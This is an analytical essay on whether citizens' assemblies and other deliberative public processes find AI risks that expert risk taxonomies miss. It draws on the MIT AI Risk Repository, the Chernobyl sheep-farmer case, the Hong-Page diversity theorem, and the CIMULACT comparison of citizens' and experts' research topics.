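# Do deliberative public processes surface AI risks that experts miss?

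## What counts as a risk that experts missed?

Deliberative public processes are organised discussions in which members of the public learn about an issue, weigh it together and give a judgment to whoever has to decide. Governments have run them for decades, on subjects from abortion to climate policy, and since 2023 AI companies have tried related methods on their own products. Some of the usual arguments for them are about fairness or public acceptance. Another is that ordinary people notice dangers that specialists overlook. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, made a version of this argument when it pointed out that nonscientists may know things about local conditions that show whether the assumptions in a technical analysis are reasonable. The report also conceded that there was little systematic knowledge of what works in public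 participation, because the agencies that ran such processes had rarely reported the results.

Deliberative public processes take several forms. A citizens' assembly typically brings together 40 to 150 people, who hear evidence over several days and make recommendations. France's Citizens' Climate Convention of 2019–2020 worked on how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 40% by 2030. The OECD lists it among the prominent examples. A citizens' jury is smaller, usually 12 to 25 people, and answers a set question after hearing witnesses. Participatory technology assessment uses organised lay discussion to judge the likely effects of a technology, usually for a parliament or agency. Denmark's consensus conferences are the classic case, and MosaicLab's *Australia at the forefront of the deliberative wave* places many of them between 1996 and 2000.

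An alignment assembly is a public input process meant to inform decisions about how AI systems are built or governed. The name comes from the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that experiments with public input into technology. Its page *Alignment Assemblies* describes a 2023 pilot with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that produced a ranked list of the AI risks that most concerned the US public. In another 2023 project, with the AI company Anthropic, about a thousand Americans helped write a collective constitution, a set of principles for an AI model's behaviour drawn from public input. Anthropic then trained a model on it.

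### How a mini-public works

Assemblies and juries are both mini-publics, which are groups of ordinary people who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgment. Members are usually chosen by lot so that the group resembles the population. According to Chwalisz (2019), many scholars consider both random selection and careful discussion of the evidence essential.

Organisers select participants through two lotteries. *Before the assembly*, a practical guide from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, describes sending invitations to between 2,000 and 30,000 people picked at random. Those who accept enter a second lottery, which balances the final group by gender, age, location and a marker of social position such as education. The group then resembles the population on those measures, but it still includes only people who were willing to come. Young, rural and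 poorer people accept less often, which organisers try to offset by sending more letters to the places where they live.

The next stage is the briefing, for which a "content group" of academics, independent experts and other interested parties prepares an information kit of 50 to 200 pages and a line-up of speakers with differing views. Members read the kit, then hear and question the speakers. They can usually ask for more speakers if they think something is missing. In some designs, they choose witnesses from a list that a supervising committee has drawn up, as Citizen Network's *How to Create a Citizen Assembly* explains.

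Members then alternate between small groups, each with a trained facilitator, and sessions of the whole assembly. They weigh options, compare experiences and draft recommendations, which go through several revisions. In the version that DemocracyNext's *During the assembly* describes, a recommendation enters the final report only if 75–80% of members vote for it. DemocracyNext recommends at least four full days for all this, and national assemblies have tended to take 15 to 25.

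Some of these safeguards make it hard to find out afterwards who noticed what. Small-group discussion is private so that members can speak freely, but this means an outsider often cannot tell whether a worry began with a member or with a speaker that morning. The vote also removes some concerns, because a hazard that one nurse sees and everybody else thinks marginal will not reach 75%. A final report can therefore leave out things that members noticed and include many that they learned from the kit.

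### Processes with little discussion in them

People often call surveys "deliberative" too. The 2023 pilot with OpenAI used a wiki-survey, an online survey in which participants vote on statements and can add their own for others to vote on. Participants don't have to question witnesses or answer objections. The organisers usually write the first statements, called seed statements, before the survey opens.

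Whether a wiki-survey counts as deliberation depends on the definition. The National Academies committee began with a very broad one, any process for raising issues and considering them collectively, under which a wiki-survey might qualify. But the committee went on to describe people conferring, exchanging views, considering evidence and trying to persuade each other, and a wiki-survey involves little of that. The OECD used a narrower definition in its comparison of 289 cases from 1986 to 2019, requiring randomly selected citizens to spend significant time learning and working together with a facilitator.

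A risk is easier to trace to its source in a wiki-survey than in an assembly. If the organisers keep and publish their records, anyone can separate the seed statements from those that participants added.

Some conventional surveys use open elicitation, in which people name risks in their own words and may mention one the researchers had not thought of. Others use closed rating, in which people score risks from a list the researchers supply. Closed rating can show that the public gives a risk more or less weight than experts do, but it cannot reveal a risk that is not on the list.

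### Which experts, and which list?

"Experts" covers several groups. AI developers build and test the systems, academic risk researchers study and classify what could go wrong, and regulators deal with breaches and complaints. Domain specialists such as doctors, teachers and fraud investigators know the settings where people use the systems. A scam that surprises a developer may be familiar to a fraud investigator, so anyone who says that experts missed a risk needs to say which experts.

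Such comparisons usually take as their baseline a risk taxonomy, a list of kinds of risk that researchers compile from papers or incident reports. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects these taxonomies. Its first version, in August 2024, drew on 43 frameworks, and by March 2026 it held 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks, according to *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). The repository links each risk to its source, with a supporting quotation, and sorts the risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines these categories, which range from unfair discrimination to the risks of many AI systems interacting.

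The sources behind the repository often cover different risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) found in *The AI Risk Repository*, whose later version covers 65 taxonomies, that documents mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 19. Fraud and scams appeared in 40% of documents, overreliance on AI in 32%, and risks from interacting AI systems in 5%. Anyone who checks citizens' remarks against a single taxonomy will therefore find many apparent gaps, most of which other experts have already covered.

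Pooling the lists creates the opposite difficulty, because the pooled categories are so wide that almost any remark fits somewhere. A home carer at an assembly might say that one of her clients tells a chatbot about his chest pains instead of ringing the surgery, because the chatbot never sounds busy. The repository's category of "overreliance and unsafe use" already covers inappropriate reliance on AI in a medical emergency, so the carer has not named a new risk. She has still contributed something useful by describing a failure mode, which is a recurring way in which an AI system, or the people building or using it, goes wrong and causes harm. A designer could also act on the detail that the chatbot never sounds busy.

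The lists also depend on who made them. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases, and that the general public usually has no part in identifying harms. Their own taxonomy has 9 main categories and 69 subcategories, and drew on a record of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. It is also slanted, because they deliberately limited it to near-term and documented harms.

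### Unlisted, underrated and neglected risks

"Missed" can mean several things. Suppose a council's engineers list speeding and parked vans as the hazards of a school crossing, and a parent tells them that for three weeks each winter the low sun blinds drivers just as the children arrive. The low sun is an unlisted risk, meaning one absent from the expert lists available when participants raised it.

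Now suppose that the engineers had listed ice on the kerb as a minor risk, and that hospital records later show it caused most of the injuries. Ice was an underrated risk, one that experts had listed but given less weight than later evidence supports. If the engineers twice reported a broken warning light as urgent and the council never paid for the repair, the light is a neglected risk, one that experts had listed and taken seriously but that those in charge had not acted on.

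A parent who complains about the light may well get it fixed, and that may be worth more than adding a new risk to a list, but the parent hasn't found anything the engineers missed. Neglect of known problems is fairly common in other fields too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 AI experts, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) note that even well-understood risks can persist when responsibility is diffuse or disconnected from those who bear the harm.

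### Why a different ranking is not yet an error

Underrated risks cause the most confusion, because it is tempting to find them by laying a public ranking beside an expert one and looking for differences. But a ranking mixes beliefs about facts with judgments about what matters. Take a steady hazard that kills ten people every year and a rare disaster that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten thousand. The expected toll is the same:

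1 × 10 = 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 deaths a year.

An analyst who counts expected deaths will rank a rare disaster and a steady hazard equally if both have the same expected death toll. Someone who dreads the loss of a whole town will rank the disaster higher, and someone else may rank the hazard higher because its victims are always the same badly paid workers. All three can agree on every number, and no further data would show that any of them was wrong.

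The question each group was asked also matters. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed estimated how severe each harm would be over five years, whereas the OpenAI pilot ranked risks by how much they concerned people. Two groups with identical beliefs could answer those questions differently.

When the public and experts disagree about facts, the public may be wrong. Undark's *To sway skeptics first listen* (2018), an article on public attitudes to technological risk, says that respecting the public's understanding of a risk does not mean holding that the public is more correct than the experts, only that it has legitimate concerns which expert assessments might miss. Showing that experts did miss a risk requires evidence independent of both the public's and the experts' risk rankings.

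### A three-part test

A claim that participants saw a risk that experts had missed should therefore meet three conditions:

1. Participants raised the point without being given it.
2. Expert sources of that date lacked it or underrated it.
3. Later evidence supports it.

Participants may repeat what they have just heard, so checking where a point came from means looking at the seed statements, the information kit, the witnesses' talks and the facilitators' prompts. Without those records, no one can tell where a point came from, even if it sounds original.

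The risks a public process raises have to be compared with expert sources that were available at the time. Risks raised by a jury in 2019 should not be checked against the 2026 edition of the MIT repository, although they can be checked against the older papers it indexes. The comparison should also cover more than one kind of expert. A search of published lists can show at most that experts had not written a risk down in public, because a company's engineers may have discussed it at length in internal documents.

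Later evidence can be an incident record, a court case or a study that measures the harm. If experts add the risk to their lists afterwards, that is weaker evidence, because the same public process may have prompted them to. Slow harms can take years to confirm. For example, a worry about children losing the habit of writing could be right for ten years before anyone can demonstrate it. A group that voices two hundred worries will probably be right about a few by chance, so the count should also include the worries that came to nothing.

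Neglected risks fail this test by definition, since experts had already taken them seriously. What remains are unlisted risks and underrated ones.

### What developers and researchers leave out

Looking for risks that experts missed is worthwhile only if expert lists are incomplete or poorly balanced. The best evidence that they are comes from *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms that have occurred.

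Rao and colleagues took the developers' view of risk from model cards, which are documents that describe an AI model's uses and limits. In July 2024 they collected 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 64,116 of the cards (14%) had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the default template unchanged. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to extract 37,401 mentions of risk, including repeats, from the 9,668 cards with real content and sort them into the repository's seven domains. In samples of 50, GPT-4o agreed with human readers 90% of the time on extraction and 84% of the time on sorting.

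They used the 967 risks then in the MIT repository to represent the researchers' view. They used 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn largely from news reports, to represent actual harms. The shares for five of the seven domains follow.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
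| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). Together, these problems account for about half of the recorded incidents. The main gap is in malicious use, which makes up only 4% of what developers wrote, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour, which is hard for researchers to anticipate and harder for developers.

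Rao and colleagues call these gaps blind spots, which is fair for the developers but a little strong for the researchers. The repository lists fraud under its own heading, so the gap is one of emphasis. Even the emphasis is hard to judge, because the shares in each column add up to 100%. Researchers who write more about inequality will show a smaller share for fraud even if they write as much about fraud as before. The incident figures also favour harms that make the news, such as deepfake scams, over gradual ones, such as the loss of a skill. For this reason, Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest in socioeconomic harm as forward-looking rather than misplaced. The comparison doesn't test foresight either, since many of the incidents happened before the developers wrote their cards.

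The developers' neglect of malicious use is harder to explain away, although someone who uploads a small translation model has little reason to discuss deepfakes, and the sample excludes companies' internal records. Ordinary people might be expected to know about fraud, since they get the scam calls, but Rao and colleagues list end users and affected communities among the perspectives still missing from their comparison.

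## Why might lay people see risks that experts do not?

People who expect the public to notice risks that experts miss usually give one of three reasons. The first is that lay people know things about their own work and surroundings that outside specialists don't. The second is that a group whose members think differently may do better than a group of specialists who think alike. The third is that a large enough group will probably include somebody who has already encountered the problem. Case studies support the first argument, a theorem supports the second, and simple arithmetic supports the third.

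### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of northern and western Britain. The government at first assured the public that there was no risk to health. On 20 June, it banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several upland areas, including parts of Cumbria, and said the ban would last three weeks. The sociologist Brian Wynne and colleagues interviewed Cumbrian hill farmers about what followed. The resulting paper, Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), became the standard example of lay people knowing better than scientists.

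A three-week ban looked long enough on the scientists' assumptions. The caesium in a lamb's body halves about every 12 days, according to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026), an account of the same events. In May the agriculture ministry had found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, against a limit of 1,000. A lamb at that level would drop below the limit in about a week if it ate no more caesium. The scientists expected the new grass to be clean because, in the lowland clay soils they had studied, caesium binds to the clay and roots cannot take it up. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. The grass took it up, the sheep ate the grass, and the cycle repeated. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012.

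Wynne describes several points on which the farmers were right and the officials wrong. Officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner valley pastures, but hill farms have little valley grass, and one farmer said it would "be reduced to a desert in days". Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on the ground would help. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fells would lose condition when fenced in, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly dropped the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

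However, Wynne does not credit the farmers with spotting the most damaging mistake, which was about the soil. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and had warned the government, which listened mainly to advisers with a background in physics. If the ecologists remembered correctly, the lasting contamination was a neglected risk.

The farmers also suspected that much of the caesium came from Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the coast below them, where a reactor had burned in 1957. Scientists replied that the ratio of two caesium isotopes in the samples matched Chernobyl. The ratio was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. The scientists later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957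 fire. So the farmers were right that some of the contamination was older, though those who blamed Sellafield for all of it were wrong. They suspected Sellafield because they remembered the secrecy after the fire and noticed that the restricted area formed a crescent around the plant. They also asked the ministry for measurements from the fell tops before 1986, which exposed a gap in the evidence, because nobody had made any.

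Judging by this case, local people know much more about how a remedy will work in practice than about the hazard itself. The farmers couldn't see or smell caesium and depended on the ministry's instruments to detect it. Their foresight may also seem slightly better than it was, because Wynne's team interviewed them after things had gone wrong, when people tend to remember the warnings that came true. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a sceptical Times Higher Education review of the book that includes Wynne's study, concluded instead that local people had great difficulty understanding the science and distrusted experts in general.

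### Patients and drug trials

Wynne's farmers had useful knowledge but could not get anyone to act on it. American AIDS activists had more success. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) describes how they made themselves credible to researchers and government officials, and so helped to change the way clinical trials worked.

One of them, Martin Delaney, had earlier taken part in a drug trial for another illness. Times Higher Education's *The guinea pigs who fashioned their trials*, a review of Epstein's later book, recounts that the drug cured Delaney but damaged the nerves in his feet. The researchers stopped the trial because of such side effects, but Delaney thought the cure was worth the nerve damage. He wanted patients, not doctors, to decide which risks to take.

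Delaney's demand was more about values than facts, so it doesn't show that doctors had missed a risk. Patients may also know facts that researchers don't, such as what it is like to follow a trial's rules for months. Only that kind of knowledge is relevant to whether experts had overlooked something.

### Does diversity beat ability?

The argument from diversity doesn't require anyone to have special experience. Its usual source is a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, which Hong and Page (2004) published in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They imagined a finite set of possible solutions to a problem, each with a value V, and one best solution, x\*. A problem solver is a rule, φ, that starts from any solution x and returns a solution φ(x). Members of a group work in relay, each starting where the last one got stuck.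 The theorem needs these assumptions:

1. All the solvers value the solutions in the same way.
2. Nobody makes a solution worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x), and a second try by the same solver changes nothing, so φ(φ(x)) = φ(x).
3. The problem is hard. Every solver fails to reach x\* from at least one starting point.
4. The solvers are diverse. For every solution except x\*, at least one of them can move on from it.
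5. A single solver is the best on average.

Hong and Page considered solvers drawn at random from the pool, with repeats allowed. They concluded that, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the best N₁ of N drawn solvers.

An example adapted from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, a critique, makes the mechanism clear.

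| Starting solution | Value | Solver 1 moves to | Solver 2 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/4 | b | a |
| b | 1/2 | b | c |
| c | 3/4 | d | c |
| d | 1 | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 reaches a value of 3/4 and Solver 2 reaches 11/16, so Solver 1 is better. But a team of only Solver 1 copies that starts at a will stop at b, however many copies it has. If Solver 2 joins, it moves the team from b to c, and Solver 1 then finishes at d.

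The political theorist Hélène Landemore used this result to argue for choosing representatives by lot. Landemore (2013) argues in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness* that elections tend to select able people who resemble one another, whereas a lottery preserves the population's range of ways of thinking. Her main example is a neighbourhood in New Haven, Connecticut, that wanted to stop muggings on a bridge. A police car deterred muggers only while it was parked there. Someone proposed lights, but a technician explained that a high-voltage system under the bridge made them difficult to install. Someone else suggested solar lamps, which the city's accountant said it couldn't afford, and another participant suggested applying for federal stimulus money. The city put up three lamps, and the muggings apparently stopped. The example shows people improving on each other's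 ideas to find a remedy, with help from a technician and an accountant. It doesn't show them discovering a new danger, because everyone at those meetings already knew about the muggings.

Landemore also considers whether organisers should over-recruit people with unusual perspectives. She rejects this for parliaments, because nobody can predict which problems a parliament will face, but accepts that it would generally make sense if the problem were known. She mentions a 2001 Australian exercise on the position of Aboriginal people, for which the organisers recruited extra Aboriginal participants. The subject of an AI assembly is also known, so by Landemore's reasoning its organisers have some reason to look for people whom AI systems have already affected, if they can identify them.

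The mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's theorem is false as stated, because it omits the condition that no two solutions have the same value. Without that condition, two solvers can keep moving back and forth between equally good solutions and never get closer to the best one. Adding the condition repairs the theorem, but Thompson considers the repaired version trivial, because its assumptions already guarantee that the whole pool together always finds the best solution and that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.

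Thompson's more damaging point is about who is in the two groups. Suppose there are six solvers, with number 1 the best. If you choose fifty by rolling a die fifty times, the chance that all six are in the group is about 99.9%. If you instead roll the die 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, they will almost certainly all be copies of number 1. The "random" group wins because it contains the best solver and five others, while the "expert" group contains only copies of the best solver, unlike any real panel of experts.

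Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which ten solvers picked at random from a pool of 6,840 beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but found that groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than a typical random group, and concluded that randomness explained the result. Singer (2018), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, replied that diversity does explain it, and that the dispute depends on how diversity is measured. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but thought the point about randomness valuable. Landemore and Sakai (2024), in the conference draft *Revisiting Plato's Cave*, answer the charge that the theorem is trivial by arguing that any theorem's conclusion is contained in its premises and can still surprise people. That's fair, but fifty copies of one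 solver are still not equivalent to a panel of experts.

Landemore and Sakai also reviewed later versions of the model, whose findings are more useful than the original theorem. Diverse groups did better than groups of able solvers on very unpredictable problems, where knowing the value of one solution gives no clue to the value of similar ones. On predictable problems, groups of able solvers usually did better, although in one set of simulations mixed groups did best on all but the very unpredictable problems. However, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, replicated two of the models and judged that they give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability.

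The theorem is also harder to apply to risks, because it works only if everybody recognises a better solution on seeing it, an ability that Landemore compares to having an oracle in the room. Residents of New Haven could easily see that lamps would light a bridge, but nobody in an assembly can check a member's warning that chatbots will make teenagers lonelier. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, built a model that needs no oracle. It still favours random selection over elections, but Benson concludes that diversity alone cannot show democratic deliberation to be better than every alternative.

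A modest idea survives, which Barrett (2025) calls "baton-passing" in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*: when one person gets stuck, someone who thinks differently may be able to carry on. This would help with AI risks if the experts were all stuck in the same place. But Rao and colleagues found that AI developers and risk researchers have different gaps, so a fraud investigator might take over from a developer just as well as a randomly chosen citizen would.

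### How many people does it take?

The argument from numbers makes no claim about how anyone thinks. Suppose that a fraction p of the population has had a certain experience, such as an automated system wrongly refusing them a benefit. If organisers draw n people at random, each has a probability of 1 − p of lacking the experience, so the probability that all of them lack it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one person in the group has had it is therefore

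1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of people with the experience | 12 people | 40 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 11% | 33% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 63% |

An assembly of 40 people will probably contain nobody with an experience that one person in a hundred has had. Organisers would need about 300 people, twice the size of a large citizens' assembly, for a 95% chance of including such a person. An online wiki-survey can reach 1,000 people fairly easily.

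These figures are upper limits, because a person who has had the experience must also recognise the harm, speak about it, and get the others to take it seriously. Somebody whose benefit claim failed may not know that software made the decision, a fraud victim may be too embarrassed to speak, and group discussion often loses information that only one member holds. If, purely for illustration, half of the people got past each step, one in eight would get past all three. For an experience shared by 1% of people, only 0.125% would then both have it and get the point across. The chance that the point comes through would fall from 33% to 5% in a group of 40, and from 63% to 12% in a group of 100.

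A small random group is most reliable at finding common harms, which somebody else is likely to have recorded already. A group of 40 is fairly sure to include someone with an experience that 5% of people have had. But in Britain 5% is more than two million adults, and complaints departments, doctors or journalists would probably have noticed a problem that widespread.

### Affected people and randomly chosen people

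Wynne's farmers were not chosen by lot, and a lottery would probably have missed them. The restrictions initially covered about 9,000 farms across the UK. If each had two adults, they made up around 0.04% of British adults, and a random national assembly of 100 would have had about a 4% chance of including even one. The ministry therefore needed to seek out farmers to learn what they knew.

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans make a broader version of this objection. They want to separate expertise from political rights, since a citizen may be entitled to a say in a technical decision without knowing anything that would improve it. They distinguish contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's work, from interactive expertise, which is enough to have a useful conversation with the people who do that work. Re-examining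 Wynne's study, they argue that the farmers had contributory expertise about hill sheep, gained from experience without formal qualifications. Calling the farmers "lay" hides this expertise and makes it easy to conclude that because they knew about sheep, the public knows about risk. Collins and Evans conclude that their approach sometimes supports more public involvement and sometimes less.

Wynne would accept part of this, since he called the farmers specialists himself. The disagreement matters more for people with no such background. How much it matters for AI depends on the risk, because far more people use chatbots than farm hills. Many randomly chosen people have children who do their homework with AI, or work shifts assigned by software, so a random group has some experience of those subjects. It would lack that experience with, say, software that triages hospital patients, where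 nurses would be the equivalent of the farmers.

Some AI failures are invisible even to the people they harm. Suppose a lender's software refuses 12% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% of equally qualified applicants from another. Each applicant sees only one decision, which looks the same whether or not the software is biased. An investigator would need nearly 4,000 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Detecting other failures requires access to the model itself, for instance if it behaves well in testing but differently in use. The farmers couldn't see caesium either, but once they could see the maps and watch the monitoring, they noticed things that bothered them, such as 13 or 14 sheep failing a radiation test and only three failing when an official repeated it. Access to data can therefore make up for some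 of what lay people can't observe, but somebody must have collected the data first.

### What each argument predicts

If these arguments are right, they should show up in what people say, and each implies blind spots as well as discoveries.

| Argument | What lay people should find | What they should miss |
|---|---|---|
| Local knowledge | Safeguards that fail in practice, and harms in their own work or home | Hidden causes, and dangers that nobody has yet experienced |
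| Diversity | Problems on which all the experts are stuck in the same way | Problems with a predictable structure, and risks the group cannot recognise when a member names them |
| Numbers | Harms that a few people in every hundred have met and understood | Rare harms, unless the group is very large |
| Experience-based expertise (Collins and Evans) | Little beyond everyday use if chosen at random, and much more if chosen for their experience | Anything that requires specialist practice or technical access |

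Each argument also implies a different source of original points. If local knowledge matters most, these points should come mainly from members with direct experience, and a group of affected people should produce more of them than a random group of the same size. If diversity matters most, they should appear only once members start building on each other's remarks. If the number of participants matters most, discussion should make little difference, and a wiki-survey of 1,000 people should turn up more of them than an assembly of 100.

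## What did citizens add in assessments of earlier technologies?

Public discussions of earlier technologies offer a way to check these predictions. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, held its first consensus conference in 1987, on gene technology in industry and farming. In a typical conference, about 14 lay people spent two weekends learning about the subject and writing questions for a public hearing. They helped choose the experts who would answer, and after the hearing they wrote a joint statement in which the experts could correct only factual errors. Because panels wrote their own questions, they could raise issues the experts had left out, but their final statements, like assemblies' reports, seldom showed who had raised a point first.

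The Board's successor later coordinated CIMULACT (Citizen and Multi-Actor Consultation on Horizon 2020), which ran from 2015 to 2018 and asked Europeans what Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme, should fund. Members of the project team then compared the citizens' research topics with 16 expert reports. This is the fullest direct comparison of citizens' and experts' contributions so far, although it covers research topics rather than risks.

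### From 179 visions to 23 topics

CIMULACT's *23 Citizen-Based Topics for Future EU Research*, the booklet that presents the results, describes how the topics came about.

| Date | Who took part | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 to January 2016 | 1,088 citizens, at workshops in 30 countries | 179 visions of a desirable future |
| February 2016 | Project partners and 10 outside experts | 26 social needs |
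| April 2016 | 30 citizens, 30 experts and 35 project partners | 48 draft research programmes |
| August to October 2016 | 3,458 people online, and national workshops of citizens, experts and policymakers | Comments and additions, which the partners worked into 48 topics |
| December 2016 | European Commission officials, experts and project partners | 23 finished topics |

The organisers chose the 1,088 citizens for variety rather than to mirror the population. They mixed ages, education levels and occupations at each table, which should help if diversity produces new ideas. But citizens worked mostly on their own only at the first step. Experts and partners decided which needs lay behind the visions, and citizens made up less than a third of the people who turned those needs into research programmes. At the last step, officials and experts merged similar topics, leaving 46, and picked 23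 of them to finish.

### How the team scored the topics

The team compared all 46 topics with expert reports that, like CIMULACT, aimed to shape EU research policy across many fields. It excluded reports on a single sector or country, though it acknowledged that these contained very detailed knowledge. This limits the comparison, because an expert who had noticed a particular danger in, say, hospital software would probably have described it in a report on health technology, which the team would not have read.

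Two readers searched the 16 reports for passages that matched the main ideas of each topic. The number of reports with a match is the topic's degree of coverage, c. Two assessors then graded how well the reports agreed with the topic:

- 0 if there was no matching passage
- 1 if a report discussed some aspect of the topic but had different goals or a different perspective
- 2 if it generally matched but lacked key components
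- 3 if it matched very closely

If their grades differed by more than one point, the assessors went back to the texts and discussed them. The team averaged the grades and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, which gave the degree of alignment, a. It then combined the two measures:

combined score = (c × a) / 16.

A topic would score 100% if all 16 reports covered it and agreed with it completely.

For example, the topic "Technology as a means of well-being" appeared in nine reports, so c = 9. Its alignment was 0.271, so its combined score was 9 × 0.271 / 16 = 0.152, or 15.2%.

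The alignment figures seem flawed because they average in a zero for each report that never mentioned the topic. Every figure the team published is a whole number of ninety-sixths (0.271 is 26/96), and 96 is the highest possible total if two assessors each give up to 3 points to each of 16 reports. The nine reports that mentioned technology and well-being earned 26 points from 18 grades, an average of 1.4 out of 3, or an alignment of 0.48. Including the other seven reports lowers this to 0.27, and multiplying by 9/16 then counts the missing mentions a second time, which lowers the score to 0.15.

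The table shows the five topics that the team discussed in detail. The third column gives the average grade among only the reports that covered each topic, calculated from the published figures.

| Topic | Reports covering it | Average grade in those reports (0–3) | Alignment, as published | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology as a means of well-being | 9 | 1.4 | 0.271 | 15.2% |
| Good food research | 11 | 1.5 | 0.354 | 24.3% |
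| Evidence-based personalised healthcare | 12 | 1.8 | 0.448 | 33.6% |
| Making dense urban areas more sustainable and liveable | 12 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 37.5% |
| Data for all | 13 | 2.1 | 0.563 | 45.7% |

The double counting affects the team's main conclusion. No topic scored above 50%, which the team took as a sign of severe differences between citizens and experts. Only 12 of the 46 topics scored above 25%, the score the team expected for a topic that half of the reports mentioned and partly agreed with. The team therefore concluded that nearly three-quarters of the topics were significantly different from what experts had proposed. But because alignment was averaged over all 16 reports, a topic that half of them mention reaches 25% only if those reports agree with it completely. If coverage is counted only once, the combined score is just the alignment figure, and at least 31 of the 46 topics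 reach 25%.

### The topics that experts barely covered

The team set aside the topics that scored below 15%. It published scores for 31 of the 46 topics, so the other 15 must have fallen below that cut-off. Those 15 are the most likely to contain something the experts had overlooked.

Gudowsky and Rosa (2019), in *Bridging epistemologies*, compared professional foresight with citizens' work to find what was unique to each. They found that professional foresight was more detailed on trends and emerging issues, while the citizens' work differed in how it put the possible effects of research into context. Emerging issues are about the closest thing in this material to unlisted risks, and the experts covered them more thoroughly.

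One of the 15 topics is almost certainly "Access to equal and holistic health services and resources for all citizens", because it is among CIMULACT's final 23 but not among the 31 with published scores. It concerns the large differences in healthcare between EU countries. Public health specialists already knew about those differences, and the European Commission had published a policy paper on health inequalities in 2009, but general reports on the future of research hardly covered the problem.

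### Same subjects, different concerns

All 31 topics with published scores appeared in at least nine of the 16 expert reports. Citizens and experts differed mostly in what they wanted from the research. On healthcare, for example, both favoured wearable monitors and services based on personal data. The citizens' topic also called for training doctors in empathy and digital skills, and patients in digital literacy, which the expert reports consistently left out. This fits the argument from local knowledge, because a health monitor is not much use if the patient or the doctor can't interpret it.

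The topic on technology and well-being comes closest to a list of risks. It includes screen addiction, exploitation at work and a thinner boundary between virtual and real actions, whereas the experts wrote more about a technology's effects on a region or the world. CIMULACT's policy brief *Outlooks of Citizens-Based Future-Oriented Agenda Setting* (2018) calls well-being and work-life balance "systematically ignored" by expert foresight. That is an exaggeration, because nine of the 16 reports touched on the well-being topic. The comparison's lead author, Aaron Rosa, is more careful in *Citizen involvement makes a unique contribution to more socially grounded research priorities*, a notice on CORDIS, the EU's website for research results. Rosa says that the expert reports generally covered the citizens' topics well, and that the citizens added a human perspective on social impact.

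Citizens and experts agreed most closely about data, mainly because both were worried about the security of personal information. The experts therefore already shared the citizens' view of the most clearly defined risk in the five topics. The citizens also asked for open data, training in how to use it and a way to use it in collective decisions. Those are goals, so an expert who left them out had not necessarily missed a danger.

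A later survey found a similar difference in emphasis. Ustenko, Fakkel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring citizen frames and their integration in the international policy process*, compared the answers of 2,846 people in 64 countries with the declaration that G20 leaders issued in New Delhi in 2023. The declaration focused more on future technology, while the respondents emphasised immediate needs such as safety and decent wages. But leaders negotiate these declarations, so omissions may reflect politics more than ignorance.

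### A check by computer

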